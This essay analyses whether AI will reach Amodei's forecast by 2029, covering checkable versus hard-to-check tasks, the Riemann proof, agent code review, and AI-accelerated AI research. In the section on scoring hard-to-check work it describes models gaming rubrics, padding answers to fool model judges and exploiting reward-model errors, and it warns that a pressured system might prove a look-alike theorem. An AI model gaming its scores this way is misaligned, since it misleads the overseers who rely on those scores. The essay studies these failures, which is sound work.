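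People can make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. Checking a contest answer is quick once somebody has written the answer key, and a good set of tests saves a reviewer from reading every line of a program. Kim's *rethinking verifiability* separates these two cases. When a coding task comes with tests, the model can check its work as it goes and keep trying until it passes. A contest problem can be checked only by someone who has the key, so a developer can train a model on thousands of old problems, but the model has to solve a new one without knowing whether its answer is right.

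Verifier's law is hard to test. Wei supports it by observing that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, but he also observes that benchmarks rarely become popular unless they are easy to check. A record made up almost entirely of checkable tasks can't show how much worse AI does on other tasks. The law also covers only checkable tasks that are "possible to solve", so an unsolved one doesn't refute it.

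Karpathy later added that ability also depends on what AI companies choose to train. A MarketNews summary of one of his talks gives the example of chess, where GPT-4 may have improved because its training data included many more games. A model's strength at programming therefore reflects both how easily code can be checked and how much companies expect to earn from it.

### Ten tasks from proofs to novels

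The times in this table are rough estimates of how long it takes to check one finished attempt. The hexagon puzzle comes from Wei, who uses it to explain AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves solutions by repeatedly guessing and checking. The last three tasks are Amodei's examples of work that is hard to verify.

| Task | How to check it | Time | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Run a proof checker | Seconds to a day | The formal statement may not match the intended theorem |
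| Smallest hexagon that holds 11 smaller ones | Measure the outer hexagon | Under a second | Almost nothing |
| Contest mathematics problem | Compare it with the key | Under a second | Somebody must solve it first |
| Program with tests | Run the tests | Seconds to minutes | Tests cover only some inputs |
| Change to a shared codebase | A maintainer reads it | Minutes to hours | Few qualified reviewers, who may disagree |
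| Factual essay | Look up every claim | Hours | Checking can take longer than writing |
| New diet | Run a trial | Years | Slow, with many other influences on health |
| Discovery like CRISPR, the gene-editing tool | Repeat the experiment and see what others do with it | Months to decades | Its importance appears late |
| Mission to Mars | Fly it | Years | Very few attempts |
| Novel | Ask readers | Days to decades | Readers disagree |

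The tasks near the bottom are hard to check for different reasons. A Mars mission has a fairly clear test of success, but a crew can't fly it a million times. Engineers can simulate the launch, the landing and the air supply separately and score each simulation. A reader can finish a novel in a few days, but there is no agreed measure of its quality, and faster computers wouldn't provide one. Progress on one of these tasks might tell us little about the others.

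### Amodei and Patel on generalization

In his February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei said he was "very confident on tasks that can be verified". He expected end-to-end software engineering in one or two years and saw no way it could take ten. His "one little bit of fundamental uncertainty, even on long timescales" was about planning a Mars mission, making a scientific discovery and writing a novel, though he was "almost certain" there was a reliable path to those too.

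The five percentage points he set aside for that doubt apply to a ten-year forecast, and he gave no separate figure for the next one to three years. The doubt should be larger over the shorter period, because some skills that would carry over within a decade might not do so by 2029.

Patel answered that the emphasis on checking suggested doubt that models generalize. People, he said, become good both at things that bring a clear reward and at things that don't. Amodei replied that generalization was why he was almost sure, since Anthropic was already seeing a substantial amount of it. He said he could be wrong if AI did all the verifiable tasks and many of the skills carried over, but, for tasks that can't be checked, "we don't fully color in the other side of the box".

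Patel's comparison with people is weaker than it looks, because people also struggle without feedback. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded together in 2009 that it deserves trust only where the environment is regular and the expert has had long practice with feedback. Those conditions can hold for chess players and firefighters but mostly don't for people who make long-range political forecasts. Still, human experts learn from far fewer examples than a model needs, which may be how they manage with slow, scarce feedback.

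Patel also objected that models confined to verifiable work might not even automate software engineering, because part of an engineer's job is writing long memos about a grand vision. Amodei replied that those memos were the job of the company as a whole, but he agreed that engineers write design documents. He added that models were already good at writing comments and were almost able to do software engineering. Patel's objection still stands, because a design document, unlike a comment on existing code, commits a team to choices that may not look wrong until a year later.

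They could both be right about generalization and still disagree about the date, because some carryover from checkable to hard-to-check tasks may not be enough to meet the forecast. Suppose AI in December 2026 can handle a half-day of hard-to-check work, and the forecast requires it to handle a month. That is 5.4 doublings. If hard-to-check skills improve as fast as checkable ones, with task length doubling every four months, AI gets there around September 2028, inside Amodei's window. If they improve half as fast, it gets there in mid-2030.

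### The mathematics results of 2026

Mathematics is the best case for verifier's law. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that in May, AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had stood for 80 years. In September, OpenAI released a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and mathematicians argued about how much credit belonged to people. Hundreds more solutions followed in October. thezvi adds that Anthropic proved VP is not equal to VNP, an important result on the difficulty of computing algebraic expressions.

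The Riemann Hypothesis came next, on November 20. It states that, apart from a known set of exceptions, every point where the zeta function equals zero lies on a single line. The function is closely tied to how prime numbers are spread out. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic worked on the hypothesis with an internal version of Claude from October 6 to November 16, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026).

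Mathematicians usually take months to check a major proof, as Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out. The volunteers who maintain the Lean language and its mathematics library, Mathlib, finished in a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

1. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
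2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and got the same proof file.
3. Two independent tools compared the theorem he proved with Mathlib's statement and found them identical.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. They ran on an exported copy, so malicious code in the original couldn't have interfered.

The third check addresses the most obvious problem, which is that a proof checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. A system pushed to produce a proof might prove an easier statement that looks like the right one. The fourth guards against bugs in Lean. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in Hindustan Times, explains that a bug in one version of the checker is unlikely to appear in another.

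The proof has held up since. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked Anthropic's shortened version and found no error, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The same article reports that Alpöge later said he had been joking when he wrote that the proof in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, a figure that still circulates.

On December 4, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) described the proof as "found and formally verified" and said that reaching a rigorous human understanding of it would undoubtedly be arduous. The institute has not awarded its $1 million prize, which requires a qualifying publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians (Techno-Science, *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026). Anyone using the result as evidence about AI can treat the theorem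 as proved.

Explaining the proof is taking longer than checking it. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understood it, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page account of its central logic on December 2. By then others had produced write-ups of 1,155 and 1,687 pages with a lot of help from AI, but no independent person had reviewed either in full, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*.

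Shortening the proof went quickly because a program can count lines and confirm that the proof still holds. No program can score how well a reader understands it. Before the Riemann proof, the mathematician Terence Tao argued that his field should give less credit for being first to a proof and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining results and finding the right proof for each (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). De Toffoli and Duede go further and argue that something people can't understand shouldn't count as a proof. Their disagreement is over what the word "proof" should mean, and this AI still meets the requirement in Amodei's definition that it can prove unsolved theorems.

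These results also bear on judgment, which people often treat as the opposite of checkable skill. Proving a famous theorem requires choosing which approaches to pursue and which to abandon. No program can score those choices when they are made, but a checker can score them later, when an approach has or hasn't produced a proof. So a model can learn judgment if its choices eventually have a clear result, which favors Amodei's forecast. But research choices in mathematics have a clear result within weeks, while in medicine it can take ten years.

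The case is less clear-cut because Alpöge directed the project toward a promising approach. He also wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). His help may have mattered most in choosing the direction.

### What happens when people judge the work

Software allows a direct comparison because the same change to a program can be checked by automatic tests and by a human reviewer. In August 2025, METR gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but METR judged that none of it could be added to the projects as it stood. Typical faults were missing tests, missing documentation and poor code quality. Fixing the code that had passed would have taken 20 to 30 minutes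 on average, about a third of the time an experienced developer needed for the whole task, so the agent's unfinished work could still save a lot of time.

In a larger comparison in March 2026, METR asked maintainers to review agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to comments. If maintainers rejected the same share today, a 70% score would fall to about 35%.

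Research papers are harder to judge than code. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A second run of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol came out much the same. Two projects are a very small sample, and authors may be hard on work that departs from their own answer. Even so, the agents could do the work that tests could guide but failed at the open-ended research the forecast depends on.

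METR's staff rejected AI-designed evaluations in November, which supports the same conclusion. Kapoor wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. But if every model scores zero, nobody can tell from the scores whether newer models are getting closer to succeeding.

Paid professional work gives a mixed picture:

- The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published in October 2025, used 240 real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video. Reviewers compared each result with what a paid freelancer had delivered. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects.
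- OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025, used shorter tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compared AI and human work without knowing which was which. They rated the best model's work as good as or better than the human's in just under half of cases, and OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2 that December.

The two differ partly because the freelance projects took people about 29 hours on average and often needed specialist software. Many of the failures were missing or broken files, which are weak evidence about judgment. In GDPval, the model gets a clear assignment with all the documents attached, so someone has already done much of the thinking that is hard to check. The three-month rise in GDPval scores is still probably the best public sign of the generalization Amodei describes, but it is more than a year old, and OpenAI may have trained its models on similar tasks.

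In fiction, imitation has worked better than scoring. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, asked chatbots and graduates of writing programs to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in passages of up to 450 words. Expert readers strongly preferred the human versions. When they fine-tuned a model on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI versions. A model can evidently learn a prose style without a verifier, but these short passages don't show whether it can sustain a plot for 300 pages or invent a style of its own.

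An informal test from November gave a similar result. The journalist Kelsey Piper gave models the lead-up to a scene in an obscure detective novel. According to thezvi, they wrote better when she asked them to predict what came next than when she asked them to write, though she still found it very hard to get good prose from them. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, by contrast, called Google's Gemini Neon great at writing. This disagreement illustrates why nobody has a reliable score for writing quality.

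Checkability doesn't fully explain which tasks AI agents can complete. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports estimated success rates inside OpenAI of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A simple version of verifier's law would predict the highest rate for infrastructure, since engineers can run it and see whether it works. Infrastructure may require knowledge of OpenAI's own systems that models don't learn in training, and a decent memo may get past a human reader more easily than faulty code gets past automated tests.

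### Ways to score work that has no answer key

AI companies can try to build a score for hard-to-check work and train on it directly, instead of relying on skills to carry over from easily checked tasks. They have four main ways to do this, and each has weaknesses the model can exploit, usually by raising the score without improving the work.

A rubric breaks a judgment into smaller ones. A lawyer's rubric for a memo might give three points for citing the controlling case, two for giving the filing deadline and one for mentioning a conflict of interest. Another model then marks each item, so a rubric that a lawyer writes in an afternoon can be used to score thousands of memos. A model trained on these scores learns to mention everything a rubric might reward, whether or not it matters to the client. It gets no points for noticing a problem that the lawyer forgot to list.

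A model judge reads two answers and picks the better one, without a list. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested judges by padding answers with reworded repetitions. Two of the judges preferred the padded version about 91% of the time, while GPT-4, the strongest, preferred it about 9% of the time. Better judges are evidently harder to fool. But the model in training also improves, and over millions of attempts it only has to find, by chance, one weakness the judge still has.

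Learned reward models are trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. The model learns to give each answer a score r, so that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If A scores one point higher than B, people would choose A about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. Companies use this method to make chatbots helpful.

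In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model is trained too hard to raise a score that stands in for human judgment. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then trained language models against the smaller ones. Scores from the small models kept rising, but scores from the large model rose and then fell as the language models began to exploit the small models' mistakes. More data and bigger reward models postponed the fall, which is a reason for cautious optimism because companies can buy both.

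The last approach is to replace the hard task with a related one that has an answer. A developer who wants good judgment about world events can train a model to forecast them and score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. For scientific judgment, the model could predict the results of experiments that a laboratory has run but not published. For fiction, it could predict the next scene of a real book, as in Piper's test.

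Forecasting scores are hard to dispute, but the feedback may take months. Developers can avoid the wait by using past events, though the model may have memorized the outcomes. If the model chooses its own questions, it can choose easy ones. A good forecaster may also be poor at deciding what to do, because predicting that an experiment will fail is much easier than thinking of one that will succeed.

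### Results that would settle the question

Several of the tests above would show generalization if researchers repeated them on a larger scale:

- METR's staff, not knowing who wrote each design, find AI-designed evaluations useful as often as their own colleagues' designs.
- Agents take on 20 or more unpublished research questions, and the original authors accept at least half of the results.
- Maintainers accept agents' code as often as code from experienced contributors, and it causes no more trouble over the following year.
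- Editors who don't know the author choose a full-length AI novel for publication about as often as novels by established writers.

The gap could instead widen, with METR's horizon on checkable tasks doubling three more times while these four measures hardly moved. At the rates seen so far, those doublings would take until late 2027 or the autumn of 2028. In that case, Amodei's half-colored box would be the better description. His forecast for programming could still be right, but the country of geniuses would almost certainly arrive late.

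Improvement on these measures wouldn't show whether a model had generalized from other fields or been trained directly on the kind of work being measured. If a company bought 100,000 rubric-graded legal tasks and its model then became a good legal strategist, the model would have learned law from training on law. That would count as much toward the forecast as generalization, but a company that had to do the same for every profession would move much more slowly than one whose models picked up law from mathematics and code. Outsiders can't tell which is happening because companies don't publish what they train on. A company could settle the question by leaving one profession out of RL entirely and publishing blind expert ratings of each successive model's work in that profession.

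## How far AI is speeding up AI research

AI now does a large part of the work of building new AI models. In the best estimate from outside the companies, from November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models nearly twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's help. Amodei's dates probably depend more on whether the pace keeps rising than on any other open question.

### What a faster pace does to the date

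A trend line drawn from past data assumes that the past pace will continue, so it will predict human-level AI too late if AI shortens each round of development. Forecasts that count on this speedup will be too early if AI's help turns out to be small.

Suppose powerful AI was still four, six or ten years of work away in October 2026, at the pace of 2024 and 2025. In the last column, progress starts at twice that pace and speeds up smoothly.

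| Distance at the old pace | Old pace returns | Pace stays doubled | Pace doubles again every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | October 2030 | October 2028 | January 2028 |
| 6 years | October 2032 | October 2029 | May 2028 |
| 10 years | October 2036 | October 2031 | December 2028 |

Amodei's window closes in February 2029. If the pace of AI progress keeps doubling, even ten years of progress at the old rate would happen by then. If the pace stays at twice the old rate, only about four years and eight months' worth would. Nobody knows how much more progress is needed, and two people who agree about today's models can still differ by years on the date because they disagree about the pace.

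METR's time horizons have doubled faster since 2024 than before, and AI's work on AI may already explain part of that change. A forecaster who starts from the recent doubling time and then shortens it further to account for AI's help may therefore count that help twice.

The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as AI that can design and develop its own successor without people. The company wrote in June that it had not reached that point and that reaching it was "not inevitable". Amodei's forecast could come true without it if AI is already close to the abilities he describes.

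### Half the work, ten times faster

If a research project needs 100 hours, half of them for coding, and AI makes the coding ten times faster, the coding takes five hours instead of 50. The other work still takes 50 hours, so the project takes 55 hours and goes only about 1.8 times as fast. This limit is known as Amdahl's law, and it also applies to what software companies gain from faster coding.

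| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the whole, if that share goes ten times faster | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| Speed of the whole, if that share takes no time | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |

If AI speeds up half of a company's work, the company's overall speed less than doubles. Most of the gain would come from speeding up the remaining tasks, but those are the hardest for AI. In the 100-hour project, they now take up 91% of the time, so an even better coding model would hardly help.

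OpenAI also warned in September that its own research could slow as hard-to-automate tasks take up more of researchers' time, and that computing power could hold it back too (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, 2026). For example, an agent that writes a training script in a minute doesn't shorten the three weeks the training run takes on the company's chips.

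The law also assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but researchers run more experiments when they become easier to set up. In August, OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person, although the company had also given them more compute.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published their findings on November 5. According to thezvi, the data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, lines of code and spending on agents. The staff also conducted about 15 interviews with key staff at the company. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown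 calls, research group says*.

The main public number comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgment was "around twice" as fast, and it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

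The figure depends on models that outsiders can't test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says the last finished training in September or October. As thezvi points out, someone looking only at the public models could argue that there was one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace.

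When METR included all developers, the speedup was only 1.4 times. Naam's explanation is that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leaders. Powerful AI will come from whichever company is in front, so 1.4 is probably the better figure for estimating when it will arrive. At that pace, the period to February 2029 would bring about as much progress as three years and three months did at the old rate. Anthropic's 1.9 is better evidence of what AI can do for a company that uses it heavily.

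METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. Of the increase from 1 to 1.9, that is about 0.7 from AI and 0.2 from everything else. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Amodei had told Patel in February that coding models sped up the company's overall progress by perhaps 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. The rise from 5% to 15–20% and then 70% suggests that AI's contribution tripled or quadrupled twice in 14 months. But the first two numbers are one executive's impressions and the third comes from an index, so the comparison is only suggestive.

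METR listed reasons why its estimate could be too high or too low. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's summary, includes them. The estimate may be too high because the index favors tasks that a program can check, because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and because other causes may have contributed more than METR allowed for. It may be too low because some growth rates have risen recently, and because the index has at times understated gains in real use.

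The reliance on well-specified tasks is the most serious of these problems for Amodei's forecast. A company's models could start improving twice as fast on tests with answer keys while their research judgment improved no faster than before. METR said it was less certain how the acceleration carried over to broader work.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Their agreement let Anthropic remove anything that wasn't public, and let METR say whether its conclusions depended on the removed material. METR's conclusions did depend on that material, which included most of the evidence METR had found most informative, such as the reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the speedup.

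Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions on the day of publication. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and added that many of its conclusions matched his own. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", but it does not appear to have done so by early December.

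Readers therefore have to trust METR more than they should need to. One reason to trust it is that METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration.

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic meets it when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Based on METR's findings, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already met it. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and did not see the unredacted report.

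### Twelve times as productive, by their own account

Anthropic staff gave much larger numbers. Those who used its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double the figure staff had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR called these answers very weak evidence. They came from informal Slack polls answered with little effort, as Infobae reports, and a gain for one employee isn't an equal gain for the company. In May, METR had made similar complaints about a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, finding the sample too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor (METR, 2026). When Anthropic published a fourfold productivity figure for Mythos, Redwood Research wanted to know what question employees had been given and how long they had spent on it (*If Mythos actually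 made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*).

METR also had reason for doubt from the trial that Patel had raised with Amodei. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. The programmers expected AI to save them 24% of their time. They took 19% longer with it, but afterward believed that it had saved them about 20%.

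In newer data that METR reported in February 2026, programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. They probably understate the gain, because many programmers by then refused to do some tasks without AI and kept them out of the experiment, and AI likely helped most on those tasks.

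An 18% saving makes a programmer about 1.2 times as fast, far short of 12 times. Some of the gap must come from newer models, and some from what people count as productivity. In a survey of AI users, METR (2026) asked separately about speed (how long tasks take) and value (what the person's team would find useful). A researcher who has AI draw 20 charts in the time she used to spend on two draws charts ten times as fast, but if she needed only three, the value of her work has barely changed.

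Anthropic engineers ship eight times as much code as they did from 2021 to 2025. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) estimated what this implied for researchers' total output, and every model he tried gave a gain of more than double. If coding were half the job and nothing could substitute for the other half, a team would have no use for more than twice as much code, so an eightfold increase suggests that the rest of the job isn't so strict a limit. Kwa assumed that each new line was as good as an old one, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. A LessWrong commenter replying to Kwa said that faster coding had let their team test more product ideas, but that good ideas turned up about as often as before.

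### Agents working on their own

So far AI has contributed to AI research mostly by assisting people. When Anthropic says Claude "leads" part of its research, it means Claude finishes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) explains. None of the tasks Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

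The uneven record of OpenAI's agents fits Amdahl's law. They succeed at 72% of technical questions but only 29% of attempts to build training environments for other models, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

According to the same article, OpenAI's agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day by October, 11 times as much as in May. On OpenAI's version of the Epoch index, the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. This speedup is much smaller than the increase in agents' work would suggest. The comparison is rough because the index covers many months before agents took on much of the work, and a model released in October reflects research from earlier in the year, so the effect may still be coming.

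The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR tested unaided agents more directly in July. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in two years, and METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each further 1% of speed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while two older models made no real gain.

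At the human price, Opus 4.8's gain was worth about $3,750. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle go into the project, though many weren't very original. The agents started from a program that people had already improved 78 times, so easy gains were scarce. But frontier companies face the same problem with their own training methods.

### Why twice the progress may need ten times the labor

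If METR is right about AI's share, researchers must be working far more than twice as fast. Cotra gets there in three steps:

1. A model's capability depends on training compute and on the algorithms that use it. Compute has grown at the old rate, so better algorithms have to supply the whole acceleration. If they supplied between half and two-thirds of earlier progress, they now have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.
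2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If both count equally, progress rises with the square root of labor. Doubling it takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the next ones take more work. After some months at the higher pace, Cotra thinks the gain in labor may need to be about tenfold.

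She means that researchers would think, read, write and do everything else ten times as fast. Hiring nine more people for each of them would achieve much less.

Cotra notes that her result is surprisingly close to the twelvefold figure from Anthropic's staff. The match is less impressive than it looks because it depends on how much weight labor gets in the second step. For algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast, labor has to rise about fourfold if it accounts for 70% of the effect, and about 21-fold if it accounts for 30%. OpenAI's researchers also seem to put a lower value on their agents. The headcount they would give up to keep the agents implied a gain of only about 1.7 times, and researchers who had sped up tenfold should have offered far more.

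If the speedup is real and keeps compounding, human-level AI would arrive soon. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, estimates from Anthropic's figures that Claude will be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

### Whether the acceleration can feed itself

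These extrapolations assume that each gain makes the next one easier to get. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out the conditions under which that would happen. They examined whether AI progress would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding staff and compute. Tom Cunningham is also at METR, and the paper came out seven weeks before the Anthropic assessment.

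Two loops decide the answer. In one, better algorithms change how hard the next improvement is to find. In the other, better algorithms produce a more capable AI, which then finds more improvements. The paper describes each link by its elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities along a loop gives its strength, and progress feeds itself if the strengths of the two loops add up to more than one:

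a + b × c > 1

Here a is the direct effect of better algorithms on the rate of discovery, b is their effect on AI capability, and c is the effect of capability on the rate of discovery. Suppose a is 0.4, b is 0.5 and c is 0.8. Then a + bc is 0.8, so progress slows down without new staff or chips. If AI becomes a better researcher and c rises to 1.4, a + bc is 1.1 and progress speeds up even without them.

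Cunningham and colleagues calculated that the condition holds if each extra point on the Epoch index raises AI research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimated that the actual gain per point since coding agents appeared was 9%. At 14 points a year, 9% a point compounds to a little over threefold a year, and 15% to sevenfold. They describe the evidence as poor and say the gain per point has been rising. Their estimate also relies on reported gains for engineers, which people tend to exaggerate, so the true gain could be below 9%.

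This is compatible with METR's finding. AI can double the pace of research while companies keep adding chips and people, even if progress would fade without those additions. The loop can also weaken later. Cunningham and colleagues say that shortages of human judgment, data, or compute for training, experiments and running agents could each cap the gains. For the same reasons, they reject the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion.

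They also distinguish narrow capabilities from broad ones. AI might get very good at improving training methods and scores on AI research tests without improving much at law or medicine. Such an AI would be a remarkable researcher but not a country of geniuses, unless it could also work out how to teach the other skills, as Patel expects it to.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that acceleration in mathematics and coding alone would change society much in the near term. His Overcoming Bias post, *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, also lists other explanations that people have given for METR's result. It could be a one-time jump, or it could come from benchmarks on which models already score near the maximum, developers tuning models to the tests, or a shift in computing power toward reinforcement learning. The one-time jump is the easiest to check, because Anthropic's pace would then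 level off or fall back in 2027.

Naam adds that spending may explain much of the acceleration, citing work by Garicano and Imas that left open how much came from AI. METR's finding doesn't settle this, because it ruled out only faster growth in training compute, and companies have also been spending far more on running agents. The median OpenAI researcher used about $1,500 worth of agent work a day in September, at the prices the company charges customers, and $2,400 in October. At that growth rate, daily use would reach about $780,000 by October 2027. OpenAI can't sustain that growth, and any part of the acceleration that depends on it will slow down too.

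## Compute, money and deliberate pauses

Amodei's forecast assumes that the AI industry will keep tripling the computing power it builds each year, that investors will pay for it, and that nobody will deliberately stop it. That pace looks possible for 2027 and doubtful for 2028. Some companies have also begun to slow down voluntarily, and Amodei wants the law to slow all of them.

### How fast the industry can build

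The industry measures data centers by the electricity they draw. One gigawatt would supply about 800,000 American homes. In his February interview with Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential*, Amodei guessed that the industry would build 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and that the amount would roughly triple each year after that. He put the cost at $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt per year. He did the arithmetic in his head and gave no source.

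| Year | Capacity built that year | Yearly cost of that capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10–15 gigawatts | $100–225 billion |
| 2027 | 30–40 gigawatts | $300–600 billion |
| 2028 | about 100 gigawatts | $1–1.5 trillion |
| 2029 | about 300 gigawatts | $3–4.5 trillion |

If the equipment lasts five years, those yearly costs add up to $50 billion to $75 billion to build and run each gigawatt. The capacity for 2028 would then cost $5 trillion to $7.5 trillion, or about 4% to 6% of the world's annual output. The capacity for 2029 would take about half of all investment worldwide. Anthropic (2026) sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in November, in the largest stock offering ever. The $94 billion it raised would pay for one or two gigawatts.

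Amodei doesn't think the tripling can go on indefinitely. He told Patel that AI might make the economy grow by 10% to 20% a year, which is far too slow to support it. But his forecast only runs to February 2029, so it mostly depends on what companies build in 2027 and 2028.

Electricity is one likely obstacle. In 2025 the International Energy Agency projected that all the world's data centers would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 108 gigawatts. On Amodei's figures, the industry would add nearly that much for AI in 2028 alone. The projection predates most of the 2026 construction, so it may be too low, but power stations take years to build. By late 2025, makers of large gas turbines had orders extending past 2028.

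Memory chips are another constraint. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the fast memory that AI chips need, and SK Hynix said in October 2025 that it had already sold its entire 2026 output. Memory makers can switch production from phones and laptops to AI for a while. After that they need new factories, which take two years or more to build, so most of the factories for 2028 must already be under construction.

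If physical compute grew more slowly, AI progress would slow by a smaller proportion, because better algorithms also roughly triple effective compute each year. Effective compute grows ninefold a year if physical compute also triples, and 4.5-fold if physical compute grows by only half. Amodei thinks each tenfold increase brings a roughly equal gain in capability. If so, progress would slow by about a third, and a goal two years away would take nearly three.

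### How many copies a data center could run

Amodei's definition calls for millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. In 2024 he expected companies to have clusters large enough for this by about 2027. An estimate for a one-gigawatt data center needs three assumptions:

- An advanced AI chip, with its share of the cooling and networking, draws about 2 kilowatts. One gigawatt therefore runs about 500,000 chips.
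- Each chip produces 500 tokens a second. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published figures in early 2025 that work out at about 1,100. Chips have improved since, but the best models are probably larger than DeepSeek's was.
- A person speaking 150 words a minute produces about 3.3 tokens a second, so ten times human speed is 33 tokens and 100 times is 333.

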